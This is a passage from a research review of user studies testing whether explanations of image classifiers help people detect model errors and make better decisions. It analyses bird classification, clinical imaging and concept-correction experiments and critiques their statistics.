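Kim and colleagues used three automatic scores that measure how well a heatmap covers the object, and found almost no correlation between these scores and participants' confidence in the prediction. The supplementary material suggests that such scores can't reveal errors because a heatmap can highlight the bird even when the network names the wrong species. One of the scores checks whether the hottest point lies on the bird. When the network misclassified a bird, the heatmap for the wrong species passed this check 83% of the time and the heatmap for the right species 73% of the time.

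At the end of each study, participants said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. Although the explanations had barely helped them find errors, participants wanted on average 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 points for autonomous driving.

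These figures may be a poor measure of how much people value explanations. The models in the agreement studies were between 66.7% and 81.7% accurate, but for driving, the accuracy people required of an alternative without explanations was always between 84% and 89%. Many participants may have had a target accuracy in mind, which would make the required gain largest for the least accurate model. Answers also varied widely, from people who wanted a large gain in accuracy before giving up explanations to people who would have switched for one percentage point.

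### Do people need to know something about the task?

HIVE is designed to keep participants from using prior knowledge instead of the explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that people can't use an explanation to detect errors without such knowledge. If they are right, participants' low scores on HIVE are partly due to its design.

Their argument uses three quantities: the true label Y = f(X) of an input X, the model's label Ŷ = g(X), and the error Z, which is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. It runs as follows:

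1. A method computes the explanation from the model g alone.
2. If people can't see Ŷ, the explanation can help them predict it, because it carries information about g.
3. If they can see Ŷ, what remains to find out is Y or Z. Given X and g, the explanation is independent of both, since nothing in it comes from f.
4. The model has no better answer to offer. Chen and colleagues assume that g contains no information that would improve on Ŷ.
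5. Someone who knows nothing about the task therefore can't use the explanation to find errors, and does best to follow Ŷ.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who sorts articles by topic without understanding human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects the word with sport, but not whether it should. A person can judge whether the word is relevant and whether it points towards the right topic. Chen and colleagues call the knowledge behind these judgements intuition, and they allow that it may be wrong. People who already know the right answer don't need the explanation, because they can see from the label alone that the model is wrong. Explanations can therefore help people spot errors only when they have some relevant knowledge but don't already know the answer.

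The argument is convincing for explanations that only list features, but less so for those that also show how strong the evidence is. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time when its prototypes match closely and 60% of the time when they match poorly, and each case makes up half of the images. Someone who knows nothing about birds could catch 89% of the errors by flagging every poor match, but would also wrongly flag 39% of the correct predictions. If there are only two possible species, they still couldn't improve on the model's label, because for poor matches it is right 60% of the time and the other species only 40%. So step 5 holds for the final decision but not for detecting errors.

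Chen and colleagues could reply that people still have to learn that close matches go with correct labels, and that this is information about the task. They recommend adding such information to explanations, for example by stating how accurate the model is when it relies on a certain word.

HIVE's participants knew that birds of the same species look alike, and the example photographs let them use that knowledge, which may be why balanced accuracy improved. But participants found BagNet's errors harder to spot on familiar ImageNet objects than on birds, so familiarity alone doesn't determine the result.

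Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who judged from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each of eight profiles came with a prediction and a highlighted attribute. Of the participants, 106 saw the attributes labeled only "feature A" and "feature B". This group agreed with 70.64% of the predictions, while those who saw the real names agreed with 54.32%.

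A second comparison used 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. They agreed with 90.71% of predictions that fitted these beliefs when the explanation highlighted education, and with 83.57% of the same predictions when it highlighted age. So an explanation that clashes with people's expectations can make them doubt a prediction they would otherwise accept.

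The predictions in this experiment were artificial and had no true answers, so the experiment measured agreement, not error detection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly validate their theorems. Doubting a prediction because its reason seems odd helps only if predictions with odd reasons tend to be wrong. BagNet used fingers in images to identify tench, a type of fish, and although that reason seems odd, the fingers were a good clue.

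Baer and colleagues cite the argument as a reason to avoid images when testing explanations, because viewers' intuitions can make up for poor explanations. They also mention an experiment on bird classification in which deliberately wrong explanations lowered people's accuracy. Non-experts were affected most, as one would expect if knowledge of the task lets people resist a bad explanation.

### Nearest neighbours and matching patches

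Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, included the baseline that HIVE lacks. Their 709 participants saw an image, the model's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Everyone first saw sample photographs of the predicted class. One group got no further help. The other groups saw explanations from classifiers that label an image by comparing it with training images:

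- kNN finds the 20 training images most similar to the new one as a whole and takes their most common label. Its explanation shows up to five of them.
- EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr start with the 50 most similar images and rank them again by how well the five best pairs of patches match. They take the most common label among the new top 20. The explanation shows up to five images with boxes around the matching patches.

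Two more groups saw the images that EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr chose, but without the boxes. Each group had about 60 people per dataset, and each person judged 30 images, drawn from equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions.

The table shows the results for birds. The balanced accuracies are as published. Some of the acceptance rates and all the d′ values are calculated from the published group figures.

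| What people saw | Correct predictions accepted (%) | Wrong predictions accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 89.9 | 58.8 | 65.5 | 1.05 |
| kNN | 96.3 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 1.35 |
| EMD-Corr without boxes | 92.9 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 1.09 |
| EMD-Corr | 84.9 | 49.7 | 67.6 | 1.04 |
| CHM-Corr without boxes | 92.7 | 61.2 | 65.7 | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr | 86.0 | 46.6 | 69.7 | 1.17 |

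Without seeing any explanation, people accepted 58.8% of the wrong predictions. Much of the acceptance in HIVE may therefore reflect a general tendency to trust a model's predictions.

Both versions with boxes had significantly higher accuracy than every other condition, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the boxes help people reject errors. In one case, kNN and CHM-Corr both misclassified a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw kNN's explanation accepted the label, but all three who saw CHM-Corr's rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that kNN's explanations mislead people because the neighbours resemble the whole image even when the label is wrong, while the patch-based methods show more varied images.

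But the boxes seem to have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. With the boxes, people rejected more wrong predictions but also more correct ones, and CHM-Corr's d′ was the same with and without them. The extra scepticism improved their scores because half the predictions in the study were wrong, far more than these classifiers get wrong in normal use. If 85% of predictions were correct, someone who accepted every prediction would judge 85% of them correctly. People who accepted correct and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the study would judge 86.8% correctly with kNN, 82.6% with no explanation and 81.1% with CHM-Corr.

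kNN's high d′ is less certain, since small changes in an acceptance rate near 100% affect d′ a great deal. The groups also saw different images. The safest conclusion is that a higher rejection rate for errors means little until one knows how many correct predictions people rejected as well.

On ImageNet, the group without explanations did best, with 81.6% correct against 75.8% for kNN, 78.9% for EMD-Corr and 77.2% for CHM-Corr. Most people can recognise these objects, so it makes sense that explanations didn't help. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that explanations did harm, because the black box's errors may have been easier to spot.

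### Prototypes for the same body parts

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2025) compares two prototype models using HIVE's distinction task, but with two options instead of four. The LucidPPN model processes shape and texture in a grey version of the image and colour in a separate branch. For each body part, it multiplies the two resemblance scores, so a head with the right shape (0.9) but the wrong colour (0.2) scores 0.18. It also orders prototypes by body part, so if the first prototype of one species shows the head, the first prototype of every other species does too.

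Ninety people, 30 per method, saw prototypes for the two species a model considered most probable, without the scores. They then chose the species they thought the model had predicted. They were right 60.0% of the time with PIP-Net and 67.9% with LucidPPN. The difference is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.044) but wouldn't be in a two-sided test.

A third model, which had aligned body parts but didn't separate colour, scored 69.9%, so Pach and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the alignment. It seems plausible that comparing one head with another is easier than comparing a head with a wing.

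Separating colour helped people with a different task, rating how much colour had influenced a prediction. In a second study, 40 people's ratings were 49.5% accurate without the numerical resemblances and 60.9% accurate with them, so the pictures alone evidently didn't convey the role of colour.

The first study used only images the model had classified correctly, so picking the model's output meant picking the true species, as in HIVE's distinction task for prototypes. The study shows that people can follow LucidPPN's evidence somewhat better than PIP-Net's, but it does not show that they would notice when that evidence leads to the wrong species.

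### Trust in a model's concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, asked a similar question about sparse CBMs, which use only a few concepts for each image. They propose a score that combines sparsity S (the share of concepts the model leaves out), precision P (the share of the concepts it uses that are really present) and label accuracy A:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

Because Clarity is a harmonic mean, one low value pulls the whole score down. On birds, one of the paper's models used about 11 of the 312 concepts per image and had S = 0.966, P = 0.538 and A = 0.775, for a Clarity of 0.72. Another used about 51 concepts per image and was more accurate (A = 0.832), but only 15% of its concepts were correct, so its Clarity was 0.33.

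Fifty participants each received 30 images, with the concepts a model had used and how much each concept counted for or against the model's label. They used the concepts to judge whether the model had classified the image correctly, from −2 (almost surely wrong) to +2 (almost surely right). A model's average rating, which Panousis and Marcos call trust, correlated strongly with Clarity (0.97) and with precision alone (0.94). Its correlation with the model's accuracy was −0.47, which wasn't significant. The reported p-values correspond to only eight models, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.94 is too small to justify preferring Clarity to precision.

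People evidently trust a model more when its concepts are correct. Panousis and Marcos infer that people can't reliably judge whether a low-Clarity model's label is right, but average trust can't establish this. If participants rated a model's correct and wrong predictions the same, at +1, its trust score would be high even though nobody had detected an error. The weak relation between trust and accuracy is another reason for caution, because people who could detect errors should have given lower ratings to models that made more of them.

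The same ratings would measure error detection if researchers reported them separately for correct and wrong predictions. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) does this for two ways of choosing the examples in an explanation. People were more doubtful of wrong predictions when shown feature-guided neighbours, rating their correctness at 2.49, compared with 2.83 for ordinary nearest neighbours, a significant difference. Their ratings of correct predictions were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35.

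## Testing whether people decide better with the classifier's help

Decision studies go beyond error detection by scoring people's final decisions against the correct answers. Researchers compare the accuracy of people using the model with that of people alone and the model alone. When people with the model beat both, the result is called complementary performance, which is rare. Nguyen and colleagues report it for both ImageNet and CUB, and describe it as a first for those tasks.

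*Explanations are a Means to an End* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

### Following right predictions and overriding wrong ones

Team accuracy combines two kinds of behaviour:

team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the model's accuracy, r is the share of its right predictions that people follow, and c is the share of its wrong predictions that people replace with the right answer. With only two classes, overriding a wrong prediction always gives the right answer.

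Over-reliance means accepting wrong predictions, and under-reliance means overriding right ones. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) points out that good outcomes require avoiding both. A single accuracy figure can hide a change in either. In an imaginary example, a model sorts 1,000 photographs into two species and gets 800 right. One group of people sees only the model's label, and another also sees an explanation.

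| | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 90% (720 of 800) | 95% (760 of 800) |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 40% (80 of 200) | 25% (50 of 200) |
| Team accuracy | 80% | 81% |

The explanation raises team accuracy by one point because it makes people more willing to follow the model, which is usually right. But they also accept 150 of the model's 200 errors, up from 120. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a hospital, 30 more missed tumours would probably outweigh 40 fewer false alarms.

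As in the bird study by Nguyen and colleagues, the result also depends on the share of predictions that are right. If half of them had been wrong, the same behaviour would have lowered team accuracy from 65% to 60%. The two effects cancel when the model is right 75% of the time. If researchers publish r and c separately, readers can calculate team accuracy for the model's normal accuracy. The calculation is approximate, because people may trust a model less after seeing it fail often.

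### What an ideal user could gain

An explanation that leaves team accuracy unchanged may have contained nothing useful, or people may have failed to use what it contained. The framework in *Explanations are a Means to an End* is designed to tell these apart. It describes a decision by four things, which the researchers illustrate with a doctor deciding on a biopsy:

- The state is the fact that the doctor doesn't know, here whether the disease is present.
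- The actions are to do the biopsy or not.
- The payoff scores each combination of action and state. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores a fixed value ε between 0 and 1.
- The signals are what the doctor sees before deciding: the X-ray, the model's prediction and the explanation.

An ideal user knows how often each set of signals goes with each state and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If ε is 0.5 and the signals put the probability of disease at 0.7, a biopsy has an expected payoff of 0.7, so the ideal user does it. The average payoff over all cases is

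R_V = E_v[ max_a E[ u(a, s) | v ] ]

where v is the set of signals, a the action, s the state and u the payoff. Without any signals, the ideal user takes the same action every time and gets R_∅ = max_a E[u(a, s)]. The difference between R_V and R_∅ is the most that anyone could gain from the signals.

For an ideal user who already has the whole image and the prediction, however, an explanation is worth exactly nothing. The model computes it from those two things, so it can't add information to them. Explanations can help real people only because people don't extract everything from the image themselves. The researchers therefore use the value of the image, R_X − R_∅, as the upper limit on what any explanation could help people achieve. They then measure how much of that value an explanation carries by itself, R_Z − R_∅, and how much it adds to the decisions people already make without it:

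added information = R_{A,Z} − R_A

Here Z is the explanation and A is people's decisions without it. R_A is what an ideal user would score from those decisions alone.

Suppose people sort two equally common species with 80% accuracy, make errors equally often on both, and get one point for each correct answer. R_A is then 0.80. Suppose also that two explanations each leave their accuracy at 80%. An ideal user who combined people's decisions with the first explanation would still score 0.80, so that explanation added no useful information to those decisions. With the second, the ideal user would score 0.90, so people missed information that could have raised their average score by 0.10. A clearer display or some training might help with the second explanation, but not with the first unless it also helped people see more in the photograph.

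That last possibility matters for heatmaps and prototypes. A box around a beak may reveal almost nothing about the species by itself, yet lead someone to look at the beak. *In Search of Verifiability* argued that explanations help decisions when they let people verify the model's recommendation. The researchers behind the decision framework disagree, because information can be useful even if it doesn't help verify a particular recommendation. For example, a warning that the model is often unreliable may lead people to use their own knowledge.

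These quantities are hard to estimate for images because no two photographs are identical, so an ideal user who had memorised the data would seem to know every answer. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had held back. The estimate depends on the grouping, which for birds could easily hide the small differences between two species.

### Two earlier studies reanalysed

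The researchers applied the framework to two experiments with text. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed when they had an explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
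|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Heatmap of important words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deception | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deception | Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | all between −1 and 2 |
| Sentiment, beer | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | all between −3 and 1 |

People were poor at detecting deception without help, so they had a lot to gain. The heatmaps and similar reviews each supplied roughly 26–39% of the information that people's own decisions lacked. For sentiment, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to what people had already learned from reading the review. The researchers conclude that their analysis would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study.

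In the deception task, people who saw random highlights improved by 7 points, even though those highlights carry no information about whether a review is genuine. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more closely. People who saw the real heatmap did only 3 points better than those who saw random highlights, and the confidence intervals overlap, so most of the heatmap's benefit may not have come from which words it highlighted.

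Neither experiment is a clear case of people ignoring useful information. A third demonstration comes closer, though it used a language model instead of people. The language model had to judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments, given up to five features of the other model's internal activity. Three features contained nearly all the available information but raised the judge's accuracy by only 2 points, and five raised it by 4.

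### Clinicians reading EEGs with a prototype model

Several research groups have tested self-explainable models on medical decisions, and Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) reported the largest gain in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity, and intensive care units use it to detect seizures and similar patterns that can injure the brain. The researchers' model, ProtoPMed-EEG, compares a 50-second recording with 45 real recordings, called prototypes. Thirty of the prototypes each represent one of six classes. The other 15 fall between two classes, because the patterns shade into one another.

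Eight medical professionals, none of them an EEG expert, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. In the session with help, they saw a comparable prototype and a bar chart of the model's class probabilities. Mean accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and every participant improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. They also took longer with help, averaging 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

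Practice explains little of the improvement. Five of the eight participants worked without the model first, and their accuracy rose by an average of 27 points when they used it. The three who used the model first were 20 points more accurate with it than they were without it two weeks later. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

The study had no label-only condition, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the prototypes. The participants' comments give some reason to doubt that most of it did. One found the probabilities useful, and another said that the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which the expert annotators largely agreed, which were probably easier than average for the model. The results support their conclusion that their interpretable system helps people classify EEGs, but don't show that it helps because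 it is interpretable.

A newer study has the same gap. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) compared clinicians working with an interpretable system and without any AI. Among eight kidney clinicians, accuracy was 10 points higher with the system, but the difference was far from significant (p = 0.62). The three junior clinicians scored 60.0% with it and 73.3% without it. Both groups were too small to provide strong evidence either way.

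### Separating the prototype or region from the label

Two studies from 2025 did include a label-only condition. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate a fetus's age from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the age on a chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

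The researchers adapted ProtoPNet by dividing the age range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 intervals, most of them about two weeks long. They also removed weak connections between prototypes and ages, so that four prototypes could show 80% of the model's reasoning on average, instead of 42%. Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate, heatmaps and matching prototypes.

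Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, tested a version of BagNet that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its training penalises evidence spread across the image, so its heatmaps highlight only a few small regions. Six ophthalmologists judged 60 images in each of three conditions: without AI, with the model's label and confidence, and with up to 12 boxes around the regions that gave the model the most evidence. In a separate check, 96% of such boxes contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked.

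| Task | People alone | With label | With label and explanation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG patterns (accuracy) | 47% | not tested | 71% | not compared |
| Fetal age (average error) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 9.4 days |
| Retinopathy (accuracy) | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 75% |

The label accounts for about 85% of the total improvement in both 2025 studies. If the same were true of the EEG study, the prototypes would have contributed about 4 of its 24 points. Neither of the two explanations significantly improved overall accuracy beyond what the label achieved. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study with a similar result for post-hoc heatmaps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap.

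The two 2025 studies are too small to establish that the explanations had no effect. For fetal age, the published changes for individual participants give a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. An improvement of 4.5 days would be useful. But participants always saw the explanation last, so practice could account for the small improvement observed.

For retinopathy, Djoumessi and colleagues argue that the boxes help with difficult cases. On images with mild disease, accuracy was 48.3% without AI, 61.7% with the label and 73.3% with the boxes. Only the boxes were significantly better than no AI. But the difference between the boxes and the label, which isolates the effect of the boxes, was not significant (p = 0.13). A gain of almost 12 points is large enough to justify a bigger study.

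The boxes had a clearer effect on speed. Ophthalmologists took 15.2 seconds per image alone, 15.9 seconds with the label and 11.7 seconds with the boxes. A screening service might value the faster reading even if accuracy stayed the same. If the readers did the three tasks in the order the paper numbers them, practice may explain some of the difference. Three of the six readers were also authors of the paper and may have expected the boxes to help.

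In the fetal-age study, the model alone was much more accurate than the clinicians with its help, so they would have done better to copy its estimates. In the retinopathy study, the ophthalmologists with boxes scored slightly higher than the model alone, but the researchers had chosen images so that the model would be right on exactly 75% of them. The model was 90.6% accurate on its full test set, so screeners using it in practice would have to score much higher to beat it.

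The type of explanation may also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the patient's own image than with prototype-based ones. This fits the complaints of some sonographers, one of whom said that the heatmaps and boxes were often unrelated to the test image.

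### Measuring reliance on an estimate

Fetal age is a number, so people can follow the model partly. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

WoA = (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − m)

Here p₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's, p₂ is their estimate afterwards, and m is the model's estimate. A sonographer who first says 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26 and changes to 27 has a weight of advice of (30 − 27) / (30 − 26) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and a value of 1 means that the person adopted the model's estimate. Collecting p₁ first also separates people who were influenced by the model from those who would have agreed with it anyway.

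The average was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was not significant. To test whether people followed the model at the right times, the researchers compared the errors of m and p₁. Reliance is appropriate if the person moves towards a model estimate that is better than their own, or doesn't move towards one that is worse. In the example, if the true age is 25 weeks, the model was closer and the sonographer was right to move. By this measure, 65.8% of decisions were appropriate without explanations and 69.2% with them, which was also not a significant difference. With explanations, people ignored better estimates significantly more often than they followed worse ones.

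This definition doesn't require deciding how close an estimate must be to count as correct. But it weights all mistakes equally, so ignoring a model whose estimate is one day better counts as much as ignoring one whose estimate is six weeks better. It also depends only on the direction of the change, so someone who moves from 30 weeks to 29.9 counts as having relied on the model appropriately, even though their estimate has barely improved.

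The effect of explanations varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. Explanations reduced the errors of six people, by up to 7.1 days, and increased those of four, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. The second person wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who benefited, though ten people are too few to rule out such a pattern.

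For the retinopathy model, Djoumessi and colleagues analyzed people's accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong. They found that AI support significantly improved decisions when the model was right, and they found no significant change when it was wrong. They infer that the model's errors did not harm decisions. However, each condition contained only 15 wrong predictions, judged by six people, so the study could have missed a moderate amount of harm.

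The boxes also seem unlikely to expose many errors. Two clinicians looked at 30 healthy images that the model had confidently labelled as diseased, and found that the boxes typically contained real abnormalities, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. A reader who checks whether each box contains a lesion would therefore tend to confirm the wrong label.

These studies all measured immediate effects. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2025 study in which endoscopists became worse at finding abnormalities without AI after using it routinely. Self-explainable models could also make people less accurate over time when they work alone, and a single-session comparison would not detect that decline.

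### Explanations that radiologists found helpful

Asking clinicians whether an explanation helped is much easier than measuring how it affected their decisions. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) did both in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*. Their model, Proto-Caps, rates how malignant a lung nodule looks on a CT scan, from 1 (benign) to 5 (malignant). It first assesses attributes that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge is. For each attribute, it finds the closest prototype, and it combines the internal representations of these prototypes to predict malignancy.

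Six radiologists judged 36 nodules. They saw only the predicted malignancy for 12 nodules, the attribute scores as well for another 12, and the scores and the prototypes for the remaining 12. The study had a label-only condition but no condition without AI. Half of the predictions in each set were wrong.

When the model was right, the radiologists' accuracy rose with the amount of explanation. When it was wrong, the attribute scores alone made little difference, but the radiologists were less accurate when they also saw prototypes. They also tended to be more confident in wrong predictions that came with explanations. Yet five of the six said the scores helped them determine malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Four thought the prototypes made their work easier. The radiologists valued the explanations as a second opinion and a reminder of the criteria for malignancy.

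These ratings can't establish that the explanations improved decisions. A radiologist who accepted a wrong diagnosis because of a prototype may well remember the prototype as helpful. An overall rating also can't show whether the explanation helped when the model was right, when it was wrong, or in both cases.

The harm is uncertain as well. There were only six nodules for each combination of display and correct or incorrect prediction, and the nodules differed between displays, so some sets may have been harder. The radiologists also worked from a single flat image, without the patient's history or the three-dimensional view they normally use, which may have made them easier to persuade. Proto-Caps is right about 93% of the time on its usual test data. At that rate, a gain of one point when the model is right would offset a loss of 13 points when it is wrong if all errors were equally serious,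 which they aren't in cancer diagnosis.

The sonographers' opinions were more informative. The more a sonographer agreed that the explanations helped, the more their error tended to fall (r = −0.74). But they gave these ratings after the task, so the ratings could not have been used to choose in advance who should see explanations. Other physicians' preferences look less reassuring. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a written report combined with boxes on the image best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Across the explanation types, half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses.

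## Testing whether people gain from correcting the classifier's concepts

In the decision studies above, people could only follow a prediction or override it. With a CBM, they can also change the value predicted for a concept. This helps only if the user notices a wrong concept, gives it the right value, and that correction moves the label in the right direction. The original test of CBMs covers only the last step, because software made the corrections.

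### Replacing predicted concepts with true values

Koh and colleagues took a model's predictions for a test image, replaced one predicted concept ĉ_j with its true value c_j from the dataset, recomputed the label, and then did the same for further concepts:

ĉ_j ← c_j, then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Their knee X-ray model uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. Replacing two concepts reduced its typical error (root mean square error) from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The software replaced concepts in a fixed order that the researchers had worked out on separate data. For birds, it replaced related concepts, such as all the wing colours, one group at a time in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups had been replaced.

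Some models responded badly to true concept values. Correcting the concepts slightly increased the error of one model, which had learned to predict the grade well at the expense of the concepts. Models whose f had learned from true concept values did best when the software replaced all ten concepts, but slightly worse than the others when it replaced none. This makes sense because an f that learns from g's predictions adapts to their errors, so a true value is an unusual input for it. Koh and colleagues conclude that developers can't use concept accuracy and label accuracy together to determine how well interventions will work.

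When f is linear, the effect of a correction is easy to calculate. Bogani and colleagues built a sparrow classifier with six concepts, each with a value between −1 (absent) and 1 (present). The label depends on a weighted sum:

score = Σ_j w_j · c_j

A positive score means Savannah sparrow and a negative one means Le Conte's sparrow. Suppose a Savannah sparrow gets a score of −0.8, partly because the model gave "striped chest" a value of −0.5. If the user clicks on that concept, its value becomes 1, which adds 1.5 × w to the score, where w is the concept's weight. If w is 1, the score rises to 0.7 and the label becomes right. If w is 0.4, the score rises only to −0.2, and the label stays wrong even though the user's correction was right.

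### How people differ from the software

The software never made a mistake when correcting concepts. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the test assumed that experts always identify concepts correctly and that all birds of a species share the same concept values. They saw the X-ray results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either one alone, but said that human studies would be needed to show this.

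CUB's crowdworkers were far from this ideal, disagreeing with the species-level labels about 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for the model. If a typical worker overwrote every concept value, f would therefore receive values further from the ones it learned from. Users who change only the values they are sure about should do better, but some will be sure about values that are wrong.

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to describe all 28 groups of bird concepts for two photographs each, giving a probability for every value they thought possible. People tended to be overconfident, giving high probabilities that were too high and low ones that were too low. When the researchers fed these answers into a concept embedding model, some corrected a wrong prediction and others made a right one wrong. Training on uncertain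 concept labels reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. The participants never saw the model's values, so they were describing birds rather than correcting a model. The researchers also deliberately included many photographs that their models got wrong.

People may also attend to concepts that matter little to the model. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) built a classifier that can predict a species from any subset of the 28 groups. It was most accurate, at 76.1%, when it used only six groups, which an algorithm chose for each photograph. Thirty people each marked the concepts they considered relevant in 30 photographs. The classifier was less accurate with the concepts they chose than with the same number chosen at random. People often picked shape and bill length, and rarely harder concepts such as the colour of the nape. They were not bird experts,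 and nobody asked them to correct anything, but users who check the concepts they find most natural might easily miss the corrections that would change the label.

One response is to let the model decide when to ask for help. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained CBMs to either predict a concept or leave it to a person. A wrong prediction costs 1. Asking costs a fixed amount λ, plus 1 if the person's answer is wrong. The model should therefore ask when

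λ + the person's chance of error < the model's chance of error

If λ is 0.05 and the model has a 30% chance of error, the decision should go to a person who errs 20% of the time but not to one who errs 40% of the time. Pugnana and colleagues used simulated experts with accuracies of 100%, 80% and 60%. With a perfect expert and a λ below 0.05, the expert chose every final label, which is accurate but makes the classifier pointless. Before using this method with real people, developers would need data on how often those people are wrong.

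People come closest to matching the software's perfect corrections when the concepts describe their own interests, which they know much better than bird anatomy. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) mentions a document recommender by Mysore and colleagues in which users edited the concepts in their own profile, making recommendations 20–47% more accurate.

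### Clinicians and blackjack players

Furby and colleagues also ran two studies in which people changed concept values with sliders. In one, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and chose between melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They all saw a CBM's label and its 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Half also saw heatmaps. The model classified 88.5% of its test images correctly, but only 70% of the photographs in the study.

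The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. Seven used the sliders and were about as accurate as the other five (78.6% against 78.0%, p = 0.46). Nobody worked without the model or with the label alone, so the study can't show whether the clinicians beat the model because of its help or because they are good at diagnosing skin conditions.

The other study had 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, who played 15 games of blackjack. They played the first without AI, and in the rest a CBM read the cards and recommended a move. Furby and colleagues scored players' moves against a published strategy guide, so luck with the cards didn't affect the scores. The study used two models. One had a label accuracy of 98.9%. The other, trained on cards with different designs for the aces and sevens, had a label accuracy of 81.3%. (The 99.8% and 96.4% in the paper's discussion of agreement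 are the models' concept accuracies.) Four groups of 13 players used each model. The table shows the percentage of moves that were right.

| What players saw | 98.9% model | 81.3% model |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Label and concepts | 91.0 | 81.4 |
| Concepts with sliders, never used them | 86.6 | 75.7 |
| Concepts with sliders, used them | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Sliders and heatmaps, never used the sliders | 83.4 | 83.5 |
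| Sliders and heatmaps, used the sliders | 83.4 | 86.6 |

Players who saw concepts without sliders agreed with the model more often than those who saw only its label (p = .036), and they chose the right move more often (p = .042). Both tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only an improvement. Two-tailed tests, which also allow for harm, would give .072 and .084, so this is weak evidence in favour of concepts. The players with the better model would also have done best by copying it.

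Of the 52 players with sliders, 23 used them. These 23 were right 84.7% of the time, and everyone else was right 83.3% of the time. The published table swaps these two figures, but only this order fits the overall average of 83.6%. The slider users were not significantly more accurate than the players without sliders (p = .27) or the players who had sliders but didn't use them (p = .195).

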